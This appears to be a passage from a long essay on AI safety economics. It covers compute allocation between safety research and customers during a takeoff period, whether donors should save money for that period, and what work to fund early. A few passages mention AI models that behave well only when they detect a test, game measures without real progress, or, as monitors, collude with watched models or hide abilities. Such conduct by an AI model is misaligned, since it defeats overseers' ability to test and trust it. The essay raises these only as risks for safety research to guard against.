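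### Why early spending wins

On the best schedule, the last unit of compute does as much good in safety research as it does serving customers, given the limit on lost services. With A for the hazard still to come, Gan shows that the ratio of safety to customer compute then falls each month at the rate

2 × hazard/A + growth of compute + growth of service quality − 2 × discount rate − 2 × growth of safety productivity

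Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger. At full speed, three quarters of H falls in roughly the last three months, so a method discovered in the first year helps with nearly all of H. Gan's main case also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, so anything learned in the final week is almost useless. Gan assumes this because an expert-level AI still under control could help align its successors.

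Learning also depends on the share of compute used for safety research rather than the amount. Five percent of compute produces as much knowledge in the first month as in the last, even though it is eight times as many chips by then. Customers would get much more from that five percent late in the period, so they give up the least if the research is done at the start. With the discount rate of 3 percent a year, this effect alone lowers the ratio by about 10 percent a month.

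By Gan's formula, compute growth accounts for about 60 percent of the fall in the ratio over the first year, better service quality for 30 percent, and the danger that has already passed for only about 10 percent. The case for front-loading therefore depends heavily on the assumption about shares. It also depends on fast growth in compute, which quadruples each year in the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, a rate that would lower the 10 percent a month to 8.

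### When AI does the safety research

A company with eight times as many chips can run eight times as many AI researchers, so its safety team should learn faster from the same share of compute. Those researchers also improve. In the main case, however, better models make capability research ten times as productive and customer compute ten times as useful, but don't make safety research any more productive.

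The next table shows the best ratio of safety to customer compute, as a multiple of its starting value, when these assumptions change one at a time. The values come from the formula and the full-speed figures for the danger still to come, without any minimum share.

| How safety research responds to compute and AI | After 12 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| Learning depends on the share (Gan's main case) | 0.11 | 0.04 |
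| Learning depends on the amount of compute | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| As above, and safety compute becomes as much more useful as customer compute does | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Learning depends on the amount, and each unit of compute does 3.2 times as much safety work every year | 1.36 | 0.85 |

The 3.2-fold figure is Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly there is a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. If safety research improved that quickly, the company should raise safety's share of compute relative to customers' share for about nine months and then lower it.

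Gan makes an exception for cases where safety productivity rises fast. For the ratio to rise, productivity must grow by at least 5.5 percent a month, or nearly double every year. With full-speed figures, it must grow by about 7 percent a month at the start and 14 percent after a year. Gan tests a threefold rise over the period and finds that it never reverses the result. But learning that depends on the amount of compute grows almost threefold when compute grows eightfold, even before AI researchers get any better.

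The trials described earlier suggest that the best time to spend safety compute depends on the type of work. AI labour could soon make experiments with an automatic score much more productive, so a company has reason to do many of them later. Where experts have to check each result, productivity may hardly rise, and Gan's early schedule is a better guide. The company should also build tests early for later AI researchers to use.

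The AI Futures Project worries that if safety gets a fixed share of compute, most of the extra time this provides will come while AI capabilities are still low. It would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with alignment. But among Gan's best plans, those that cut capability research mostly cut it early, because an early delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before every later capability level. Much of this disagreement is about whether safety research becomes more productive as AI becomes more capable.

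### Safety spending in a richer society

By contrast, as Gan explains, two growth models of existential risk shift resources towards safety as society gets richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. People who already have plenty lose less by giving up a little consumption to stay alive. Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, while Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) divides scientists between consumption and safety technology.

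Gan's customers also get more services as compute grows, but each share of compute they give up becomes more costly to them. This follows from how Gan values services. Suppose compute grows eightfold and customers give up one percentage point of it:

- If value grows with the square root of services, as Gan assumes, the loss is 2.8 times as large as at the start.
- If each doubling of services adds the same value, the loss doesn't change.
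- If value approaches a ceiling, and each doubling of services halves the remaining gap, the loss is an eighth as large.

Gan cites an estimate that a 1 percent fall in the price of language-model output raises demand by just over 1 percent, at least in the short run. This estimate implies a value close to the middle case. If it is right and learning depends on the amount of compute, Gan's general formula implies that safety's share should keep rising until about month 14.

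Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) is about the size of the budget. Its last page raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips used for AI, to pay for safety research. Gan takes the customers' loss as given and finds the best use for it. Tripling the permitted loss to 34.5 percent of services lowers the risk under the customer-funded twelve-step plan from 51 to 36 percent, but doubling that loss lowers the risk only to 30 percent. Whether the larger budgets are worthwhile depends on how much society would pay for the lower risk, which Gan doesn't estimate.

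### How the cost of safety changes

A developer's *safety tax* is how much it must invest to keep its systems safe. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects this tax to rise and then fall during the transition to very powerful AI. It is low at first because systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent power base or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. It then falls because, by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to align and supervise it.

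The peak is also when capability research is most likely to have pulled ahead of safety research. By then, AI may do some kinds of research far better than people and others hardly at all, and capability research has better measures of success. If AI automates safety research first, the tax falls. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture, but uses it to argue for more work aimed at the peak while work on the first dangerous systems continues.

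Gan's takeoff period ends when AI surpasses top experts, which may be close to where Cotton-Barratt's most dangerous period begins. Gan also tests a case where danger continues after takeoff, with models in use remaining a quarter as dangerous at first and becoming less so as knowledge grows. In that case, the risk is 96 percent at full speed and still 85 percent with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent. Knowledge gained late is worth more because there is still danger to prevent. This slows the shift of compute from safety to customers but doesn't reverse it under Gan's other assumptions.

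Competition can make the rising cost worse. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race each other and split the compute they buy between safety and performance. If both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when each 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by more than 1 percent. If each such gain lowers safety by 2 percent, and a developer gets eight times as much compute but keeps the same split, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90 to 76 percent. To stay as safe as before, it would have to spend a larger share of its compute on safety.

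Gan's model has only one company and uses a 12-month limit on delays in place of a rival. Gan applies the same takeoff model to competing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and to agreements between countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking compute from capability research delays new models by about three days for each percentage point, while taking it from customers doesn't change their dates. The delay gives knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but people also live with the models already in use for longer. Gan finds that, starting from the constant-share plan, a unit of safety compute cuts H by 25 percent more when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers.

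A delay can also leave customers with less compute overall. In Gan's model, the company no longer needs capability research once the takeoff period ends and can give those chips to customers, so a longer period makes customers wait longer for them. If customers could then use more than about 64 percent of the company's compute, the extra safety compute during the period should come from their share, but if they could use less, some should also come from capability research. At the main budget, this choice has little effect on risk, because a twelve-step plan that can also cut capability research lowers risk by at most 0.9 percentage points compared with one that takes compute only from customers.

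Extra safety compute should come from capability research rather than customers when research initially takes more than about 64 percent of compute. Customers then have a smaller share and lose more from each further cut, while slowing research causes less delay. Anthropic's October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. However, the remaining 73 percent includes free users and other internal work, so the research share could be below the cutoff. Larger safety budgets also favour taking compute from research. Above a 30 percent loss of services, research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it frees.

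In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines a more extreme form of front-loading, in which the company first devotes all its compute to safety and then restarts capability research. Since compute quadruples in a year, a company that restarts a year late can follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. One version leaves an 8 percent risk, even with safety research less productive than in the main case, but customers get nothing for two years. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing during that time, though a real company with no sales would struggle to pay for that growth.

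### What companies spend now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, and that AI-driven research used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the safety figure relies on labels applied on a best-effort basis.

It is also a share of research compute, while Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that was still true in July, safety received roughly 4 percent of all compute. Gan's constant-share plan would nearly quadruple that share, and the first stage of the two-stage plan would raise it more than sixfold.

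Comparable figures for other companies are hard to find. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of publications at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by having a language model classify the papers' titles. But a short paper can require a huge experiment, so safety's share of publications is a poor guide to its share of compute.

A regulator may have to set a minimum share before anyone knows how productive safety research is. In Gan's tests, not knowing this hardly changes the best constant share, but whether safety work also advances capability matters a lot. If it does, new models arrive sooner and customers lose less than expected, so the regulator could have required more safety research. At the main budget, not knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability adds five to six percentage points to the risk.

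Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor how it allocates compute. The evaluators would need to track the shares going to safety and to customers throughout the takeoff period, because one week's figure can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

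## Whether donors should save for the takeoff period

Unlike AI companies, which cannot store unused chip time, donors can save their money for later. In a 2026 podcast conversation about early-stage research, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, senior research fellows at Forethought, argued that large donors should spend most of their philanthropic money during the takeoff period rather than before it. They call this period the intelligence explosion.

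MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving is partly financial. They think a donor who expects AI to transform the economy should also expect good investments to grow 10 to 100 times, and that market prices don't yet reflect this. They also argue that a charity that suddenly gets ten times its usual budget can't find ten times as many good staff, but AI would remove that limit if it could fully replace people. Finally, they expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when AI can do intellectual work cheaply but large institutions haven't adjusted, so a donor who adapts faster can achieve a lot with little money.

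They also say that money can still do good after AGI arrives, while AI is transforming the world. If they are right, donors have much less reason to hurry than in Cook and Corlouer's main model.

MacAskill and Davidson themselves raise several doubts about saving. New donors may crowd out old ones, heavy spending may attract people who only want the money, and a richer world may offer fewer good opportunities. A donor's values may also change during a long wait, though the donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the whole argument could fail if learning to give well on a large scale takes years of real-world experience that no amount of AI thinking can shorten.

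MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, replied to the draft in August 2026, saying that 30 to 50 percent would be better. Counted from that month, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5 percent of the budget a year and Manifund's is 9 to 15 percent. Cook and Corlouer recommended at least 5 percent a year.

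### Aims besides keeping control of AI

MacAskill and Davidson want to spend the money on more than preventing people from losing control of AI. Some of their examples bear directly on that problem, such as information security and working out what happens inside AI models. But they also discuss how to avoid a world in which only a small elite has superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. They would direct AI researchers to defences against biological weapons too, and to fields that require little besides thinking, such as population ethics and the theory of collective decisions. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss the challenges that would remain even if AI never took over, and ways to spend money after superintelligence arrives.

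According to Manifund's reply, these aims explain much of the disagreement. MacAskill believes that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so steering towards the best ones may be worth more than reducing the risk of extinction. A donor with that goal can still use money late in the takeoff period, and perhaps after it. A donor who only wants to prevent loss of control has to spend early enough for companies to use the results before control is lost.

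The case for saving is mostly about spending during the takeoff period, because saving to spend afterward looks weak. One analyst of AI safety funding considered saving to buy control of distant galaxies, in case today's property rights survive superintelligence. The analyst judged this worse than giving more to AI safety now, even for a donor whose investments grow 100-fold as a share of the world's wealth.

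### The case against waiting

Manifund's main objection to saving is that other donors' money will grow faster than a saver's investments. Few people who expect transformative AI by 2029 keep their wealth in cash. Many own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI that they have promised to donate but can't yet sell. When AI shares rise, these donors' money grows along with the saver's.

In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding in the area, or wait until the money has grown tenfold. By then, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give would also have grown tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion would be a small addition to $1 trillion a year.

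Manifund also thinks that giving now creates better opportunities one to five years later. New organisations take time to work out what to do and to earn people's trust, and donors learn by seeing which of their grants worked. Manifund is also uneasy about MacAskill's suggestion that an aligned AI could run a donor's foundation. It thinks that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment seems close to letting AI take over.

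In a passage that a reader quoted below Manifund's essay, Mowshowitz argues more harshly that late money does little good however things turn out. Either people will be dead or will have already lost, or things will be going well, in which case funding will be plentiful and "the points of highest leverage will be gone". Mowshowitz accepts some hedging between possible futures but objects to investing in AI for this purpose, partly because such investment may speed up AI.

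How much investing in AI companies speeds up AI depends on which shares the donor buys. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised about $81 billion (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Money paid for new shares in a listing goes to the company, which can spend it on chips. Someone who bought the shares a day later paid another investor, which helps the company only indirectly.

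Mowshowitz's two outcomes come after the takeoff period, but the savers plan to spend during it. If that period lasts 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, they may have time to spend their money before either outcome is settled. The objection is strongest if the period is very short or the important decisions come at its start.

MacAskill still supports giving in the meantime. Manifund quotes him as seeing opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year now, and as favouring grants that will let a donor give more, and more effectively, when the crucial time comes. Manifund mostly agrees, but thinks ordinary grants do this too, because an organisation founded now can use much more money in 2029. If many of today's safety grants count as preparation, the two positions are closer than the figures of 5 percent and 30 to 50 percent make them look. Some of Manifund's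 alternatives, though, are not research, the most prominent being the American elections.

### How much safety money is coming

Manifund's argument depends on how quickly safety funding grows. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and that the total would soon exceed $1 billion. The analyst mentioned above estimated that AI safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year and that almost $100 billion might eventually go to AI safety, mostly from Anthropic's founders, staff and investors. Someone else the analyst trusted put the eventual amount at $40 billion.

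Estimates for all causes are larger. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Spending 10 percent a year would come to $40 billion. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replies that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities.

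Much current giving goes to causes other than AI safety. Berger said Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). About half of that is for global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year on causes that include disease prevention and AI safety.

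Anthropic's listing has brought the new money closer. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. But the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

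A grant made this winter therefore competes with much less money than one made in 2028 probably will. The analyst expected safety giving to rise only to about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's shareholders could sell their shares, and advised funders who expect some of the later money to spend more now. But the analyst estimated that there is about 30 times as much money as safety organisations can absorb. Buying AI labour during the takeoff period is one of the few uses that might absorb the rest. On this view, donors should spend faster than they do today, but they will have to save most of the money anyway.

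### Later value over present value

One expression covers most of the dispute:

value of a saved dollar ÷ value of a dollar spent now = p · g · v / F

- p is the chance that the money still matters when the donor spends it.
- g is the factor by which the investment grows.
- v is the research a dollar buys later, relative to now.
- F is total safety funding later, relative to now.

This is the first section's rule with F added, except that p there meant the chance of being too late. The expression assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. That fits the analyst's guess that doubling the rate of safety giving would roughly halve what the next dollar achieves, although the guess is about today's charities.

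For example, with p = 0.5, g = 10 and F = 30, a saved dollar is worth about 0.17 times as much as a dollar spent now if it buys the same amount of research later (v = 1), and about 1.7 times as much if it buys ten times the research (v = 10). Saving and spending now are worth the same when v = 6.

In Manifund's example, the saver's share of total funding falls from a half to 1 percent, so g/F is 0.02. For waiting to break even, v would have to be 50 if the money is certain to matter, and 100 if p is 0.5. The example probably overstates the problem for AI safety, because the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects is more than twice Berger's figure for all causes, and safety will get only part of it. If safety funding grows from $1 billion to $10 billion a year before any investment gains, v has to be 20 when p is 0.5.

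The investment gains don't matter in that calculation, because if every donor's money grows tenfold, g and F both rise tenfold. High returns help a saver only as far as they exceed the returns of other safety donors, who already own a lot of AI shares. MacAskill and Davidson's 10-to-100-fold growth is therefore a weaker argument for saving than it first appears. Their stronger argument is that AI labour will raise v.

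The same expression shows what all safety funders should do if they act as one fund. If the fund spends a share s now and invests the rest, F is g(1 − s)/s. The best plan makes a saved dollar worth exactly as much as one spent now, so

s = 1/(1 + p·v)

Investment growth cancels out here too, as the interest rate can in Ramsey's formula. The table shows the best share of the money to spend before the takeoff period.

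| Research per dollar later, v | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 40 | 20% | 5% | 3% |

MacAskill's 5 percent fits an even chance that the money still matters and a roughly fortyfold rise in what a dollar buys. Manifund's 30 to 50 percent fits the same chance and a roughly two- to fivefold rise. Neither side derived its figure this way, and both were advising individual donors, but the comparison shows how much AI labour would have to raise what a dollar buys to justify saving. Mowshowitz's view corresponds to a low chance that the money still matters. If that chance is 0.1, the fund should spend half its money now even if a later dollar buys ten times as much research.

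A small donor can't choose s for the whole field. Suppose the field eventually spends $100 billion, with $5 billion spent by the end of 2029 and the rest during the takeoff period. Then s is 5 percent, and with p at 0.5, the small donor should give now unless v is above 38. If the total is only $40 billion, the threshold is 14. This agrees with MacAskill and Davidson's view that small donors have much less reason to wait.

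### Crowding by research as well as money

The expression may be too kind to cheap AI labour. It makes a later dollar less valuable when other donors spend more money, but not when they get more research for it. If everyone can buy cheap AI labour, the extra research crowds the field too. With the parallel-work exponent, λ, the ratio becomes

p · g · v^λ / F^(1−λ)

With the same p, g and F as before, a saved dollar compares with one spent now as follows.

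| | v = 1 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value falls in proportion to funding | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| λ = ½ | 0.91 | 2.9 |
| λ = ¼ | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Waiting almost breaks even at λ = ½ without any fall in the price of research, but at λ = ¼ it doesn't break even if the price falls tenfold.

The analyst argues that extra safety money achieves less than the money before it, because new organisations are weaker than existing ones and the first hundred researchers already work on the most important problems. Copies of a good AI researcher would help with the weak organisations, but they would still have to work on less important problems once the most important ones were taken. A donor who expects AI to end the hiring bottleneck should therefore still expect large sums to do less good per dollar than small ones.

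### Whether saved money could buy the labour

Donors who save also have to find someone who will sell them AI labour. In the short run, the number of chips is fixed, so extra money mostly raises their price. Stan reports that Anthropic had $16.2 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, so donors who spent $30 billion a year on AI labour would be spending nearly as much as all of Anthropic's customers were then. The industry will have more chips by the takeoff period, but AI companies will also want more of them for their own research.

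In the illustration with v = 10, the advantage of waiting would disappear if competition for chips raised the price of AI labour by just two thirds. Shares in chipmakers would partly protect a donor, because a shortage that makes compute expensive would probably also raise chipmakers' profits. But other safety donors own such shares too, and the field as a whole can't buy more chips than exist.

Donors may be unable to buy the best AI labour at any price. IFP's warning about a growing gap between internal and public models matters because v depends on the share of research tasks that a donor's AI can do. Suppose a company sells a model that can do 75 percent of the tasks but keeps to itself one that can do 90 percent. In the earlier table for a labour elasticity of ½, a later dollar of AI labour is worth 1.2 times as much as one today at the 75 percent share and 25 times as much at the 90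 percent share. With p, g and F as above, a saved dollar would be worth about 0.2 times as much as one spent now if the donor had to use the public model, and about 4 times as much if the donor could use the internal one.

Manifund's discomfort about giving AI so much money also has a practical side. If people have to check the work, and their time keeps v at 2, the ratio is only 0.33. Donors also need people to choose projects. If safety funding reached $30 billion a year, each of Hazell's 60 grantmakers would have to place $500 million a year. AI could do some of this, but a donor who relies on AI to choose the projects, carry them out and check the results has to trust it before the research has shown whether it is trustworthy.

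### Savings that fall with AI shares

Invested savings can lose value quickly. Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq index by 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 by 11.6 percent, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia was one of the obvious investments named in the comments on Manifund's essay. One commenter, who also owned AI shares, had objected that if their high returns were so predictable, more people would already have bought them.

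CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on November 19, and that the company was worth more than $2 trillion at that day's peak. The shares closed at $81.91 on November 24, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The founders' pledge would be worth about $150 billion at the first price and about $110 billion at the second. A brief fall in prices is weak evidence about returns over several years, and some early holders of AI shares still have large gains. But a donor may need to sell in a particular month, and the takeoff period could begin during a slump.

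The Next Web argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for independent checks on AI companies just when the case for those checks grew stronger. The case might not always grow stronger, because a slump could also slow AI development. But safety funding would certainly suffer if all its donors owned AI shares.

The effect is less obvious for an individual saver, because a slump lowers both g and F. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. In the boom, AI shares rise tenfold and safety funding thirtyfold. In the slump, AI shares halve and safety funding grows only 1.5-fold. The table gives g/F, the growth of the saver's money relative to the growth of total funding.

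| Saver's investment | Boom | Slump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cash | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

On average, the AI shares end up worth more than five times as much as the cash, but the cash does slightly more good. The cash does the most good when other donors have lost their money.

AI shares do better if AI labour becomes cheap only in the boom. If v is 10 in the boom and 1 in the slump, the average rises to 1.8 for AI shares and 0.5 for cash. Even if half the booms leave no time to spend the money, AI shares average 1.0 and cash 0.42. Someone saving specifically to buy AI labour therefore has a reason to own AI shares despite the risk of a crash, but someone who wants to keep safety organisations running through a slump would do better to hold something else.

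## What is worth paying for before AI labour is cheap

A donor might spend 5 percent of the money early, following MacAskill, or six to ten times as much, following Manifund. In either case, a reasonable rule is to buy early what AI labour will need but can't quickly supply, and to postpone what it will soon do cheaply.

In 2014, before AI labour was useful, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that early work is badly aimed. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

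Other work is worth more if done early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. People who learn a skill early have longer to use it, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Ord guessed that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Research with many stages also needs an early start, though Ord was least sure about this because the business examples suggested a head start of at most a couple of years.

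When Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050. A field that grows by 20 percent a year takes 25 years to grow a hundredfold, but grows by only 44 percent in two years. The case for recruiting is therefore much weaker now. The case against specific research is also much weaker, because people can already study models that do part of the work of AI researchers. The case for setting direction has weakened less, since a good decision can redirect AI labour as soon as there is any.

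### The cost of starting late

Suppose a funder has $10 million for AI labour and plans to spend it evenly over an 18-month takeoff period. The AI researchers can't do anything useful without a test of whether their methods work, and people need six months to build one. If people don't start building the test until the period begins, the funder has to spend all the money in the remaining 12 months. With a parallel-work exponent, λ, of ½, this is as bad as losing a third of the money, so having the test ready at the start is worth up to $3.3 million.

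If AI could build the test in one month, having it ready would be worth only about $560,000. Then $1 million would be too much to pay for the test today, although it was a reasonable price in the first case. The funder therefore needs to estimate how long each project will take once AI labour is cheap.

Some things will probably stay slow even with powerful AI. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that single improvements to hardware and physical security will still take months or years. Changing how an organisation works also takes that long.

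Putting new AI labour to use takes time too. Ryan Greenblatt describes an optimistic case with one year of research at three times the normal speed and another at ten times. Safety research might lose half of the benefit to slow adoption, safety precautions and work that is hard to speed up, leaving about six extra years' worth of progress. If better preparation cut the loss from half to a third, the field would gain nearly two more years' worth of progress.

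### Tests, data and tools

A clear definition of success is the strongest candidate for early money. The Apollo essay predicts that people will have to choose among thousands of AI proposals with little time for each. They will need several measures of progress, because an AI may learn to satisfy one without making any real progress. They will also need the measures in the right order. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test, so researchers have to be able to detect this awareness before they trust any test of the model's alignment.

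A test takes perhaps a few months to develop when researchers already know what they want to measure, and years when they don't. The argument against paying for tests now is that AI will soon write them. The Apollo essay suggests that specialised systems could maintain millions of good tests at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research. A funder should therefore pay people to decide what a test must measure and check that it does so, and leave most of the test cases to AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that training AI to do well on one measure can improve its other abilities, so some safety tests may speed up capability research.

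Data collection is harder to postpone, because AI can't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of good work, known mistakes, and researchers' notes and conversations, much of which is usually thrown away. Carlsmith lists scarce data among the practical reasons that automated alignment research might fail. Recording costs little, but researchers may write less frankly if they expect a model to train on their notes, and the data may be less useful if future models need fewer examples.

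Tools are less worth paying for, because companies have their own reasons to build them. According to Africa, Anthropic thinks the remaining obstacles to automating its research are that its models lack context and tools, and it is working on both. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect outsiders to speed up the most commercially attractive applications by only weeks or months. They think outsiders could speed up applications that the market neglects by many months or even years.

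One neglected tool might be a set of procedures that improves safety as soon as a new model is ready. The Apollo essay gives the example of using a trusted model to watch a less trusted one. Before the new monitor arrives, researchers prepare tests of whether it would collude with the model it watches, is hiding its abilities or has dangerous aims. If it passes, they can start using it at once. Without tests ready, they might spend the first months of its useful life designing them.

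Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought in early 2025 that around 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful AI applications, perhaps rising to more than half later. Their figure covers work on data, tests and persuading companies to provide compute, as well as tools. It would seem high for tools alone, since the next model may replace many of them.

### Research plans that AI can carry out

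One safety researcher, who studied how models work inside and how to detect unusual activity there, worried that it was the wrong time for this research. Future AI could probably do much of it, and people might not need the results to use that AI safely. If both are true, the research can wait.

The second condition matters because a safeguard for the first automated researchers has to exist before they start. The researcher therefore favoured testing whether people can use untrusted AI safely, and doing conceptual work that can't safely be left to AI but would give AI a lot to do afterwards. For example, AI may be bad at deciding what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour, but once people settle on a definition, AI could search for explanations that meet it.

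*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) argues that coding agents may also make good ideas worth much more than good execution in software. The Apollo essay suggests that researchers in fields close to automation should spend some of their time writing proposals instead of running experiments. This works best for projects that AI can run in parallel. In a long sequence of experiments, each depends on earlier results, so researchers can write down less in advance.

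Writing a detailed proposal might take a few weeks, but developing the definition behind it might take years. Proposals also go out of date quickly. According to the Apollo essay, almost all such preparation will probably become obsolete once AI matches top human safety researchers, and the aim is only a head start of months or years. Epoch AI found that models can already suggest promising directions, so a list of topics has little value. A useful plan would specify the experiment and what result would justify abandoning the idea, because the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up too easily.

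### Reviewers

Expert checking may limit how much AI research anyone can use, and training a reviewer is slow. Suppose someone from a related field needs 18 months of training, at the earlier salary of $330,000 a year, and can then check 200 results a year. If they finish training when an 18-month takeoff period starts, they can check 300 results during it, and the training adds $1,650 to the cost of each, about the same as paying them for the day it takes to check it. If they finish a year later, they can check only 100 results, and the training adds $4,950 to each.

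Those figures leave out any useful work the trainee does while learning, but also the time experts spend teaching. A field short of reviewers has to use some of them as teachers, which reduces how much work it can check now so that it can check more later. Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast can also lose its values or become more likely to collapse. The strongest reason to wait is that AI may itself become a good reviewer, in which case a funder would have paid for a skill that is no longer scarce.

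Experienced researchers may need only a few months to learn to review AI work, so a funder with little time should start with them. Doctoral students take longer to train, so funding them makes more sense if the takeoff period comes later. They are more useful if they learn to choose problems and judge evidence than if they specialise in one method, because general skills are still valuable when the field changes direction.

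### Access to models and compute

Access can be a problem for safety teams inside companies as well as for donors. According to the Apollo essay, safety methods involving large training runs will depend on getting compute when everyone at the company wants it, which probably takes a lot of internal preparation. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also recommend building support among the people who will allocate compute.

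These negotiations could easily take most of a year. A donor can pay for the lawyers and evaluators who conduct them, but the company decides what access to grant. Companies do sometimes let outsiders in, as Anthropic did with METR for some weeks, though they may limit what the outsiders publish.

The case against these agreements is that companies can break their promises, or the promises can become outdated. A right to use a named model is worth little once the company has a much better one, so an agreement should cover the strongest model that the company's own researchers use. It should also cover chip shortages, when the company will most want to cut the safety team's share.

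Donors have less reason to buy chips early, because they can rent them quickly. Someone who fears a shortage could instead pay for the right to rent later at a fixed price. If there is a one-in-four chance that the price doubles, the right to $10 million of chip rental at today's price is worth about $2.5 million.

### Experiments worth doing anyway

Postponing everything that AI will soon do would be a mistake, because people need experiments to form good concepts. For example, a definition of a good explanation may sound right until someone applies it to a real model. The researcher who doubted the timing of their own work made this point, and a commenter added that doing the work by hand could teach people how to automate it. Ord also allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk is real, earn academic respect for the field, or help with recruiting and fundraising.

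Experiments done for these reasons can be smaller than experiments done for their results. A team may need to try a definition on only three or four models to find out whether it makes sense, and can leave applying it to a thousand until AI labour is cheap. Large engineering projects can often wait too. In one example, a researcher spends six months on ten small projects and then two months on a big one with AI's help, instead of spending seven months on the big one now.

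Early experiments can also mislead, because today's models are stand-ins for the ones people are worried about. A critic of such practice research argued that people who take its results too seriously will enter the crucial period with confident but wrong ideas, and might miss a fatal problem that someone with no theory would have noticed. This is a good reason to distrust early conclusions about how future models will behave, but a much weaker reason to avoid experiments that expose a bad definition.

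Nobody can predict very well which work AI will take over first, either. The same researcher thought the field should perhaps keep a mix of projects not extremely different from the one it would choose if it ignored automation. The clearest exception is work that can be scored automatically, which can usually wait unless people need its results before AI labour arrives.

### If only the next year counts

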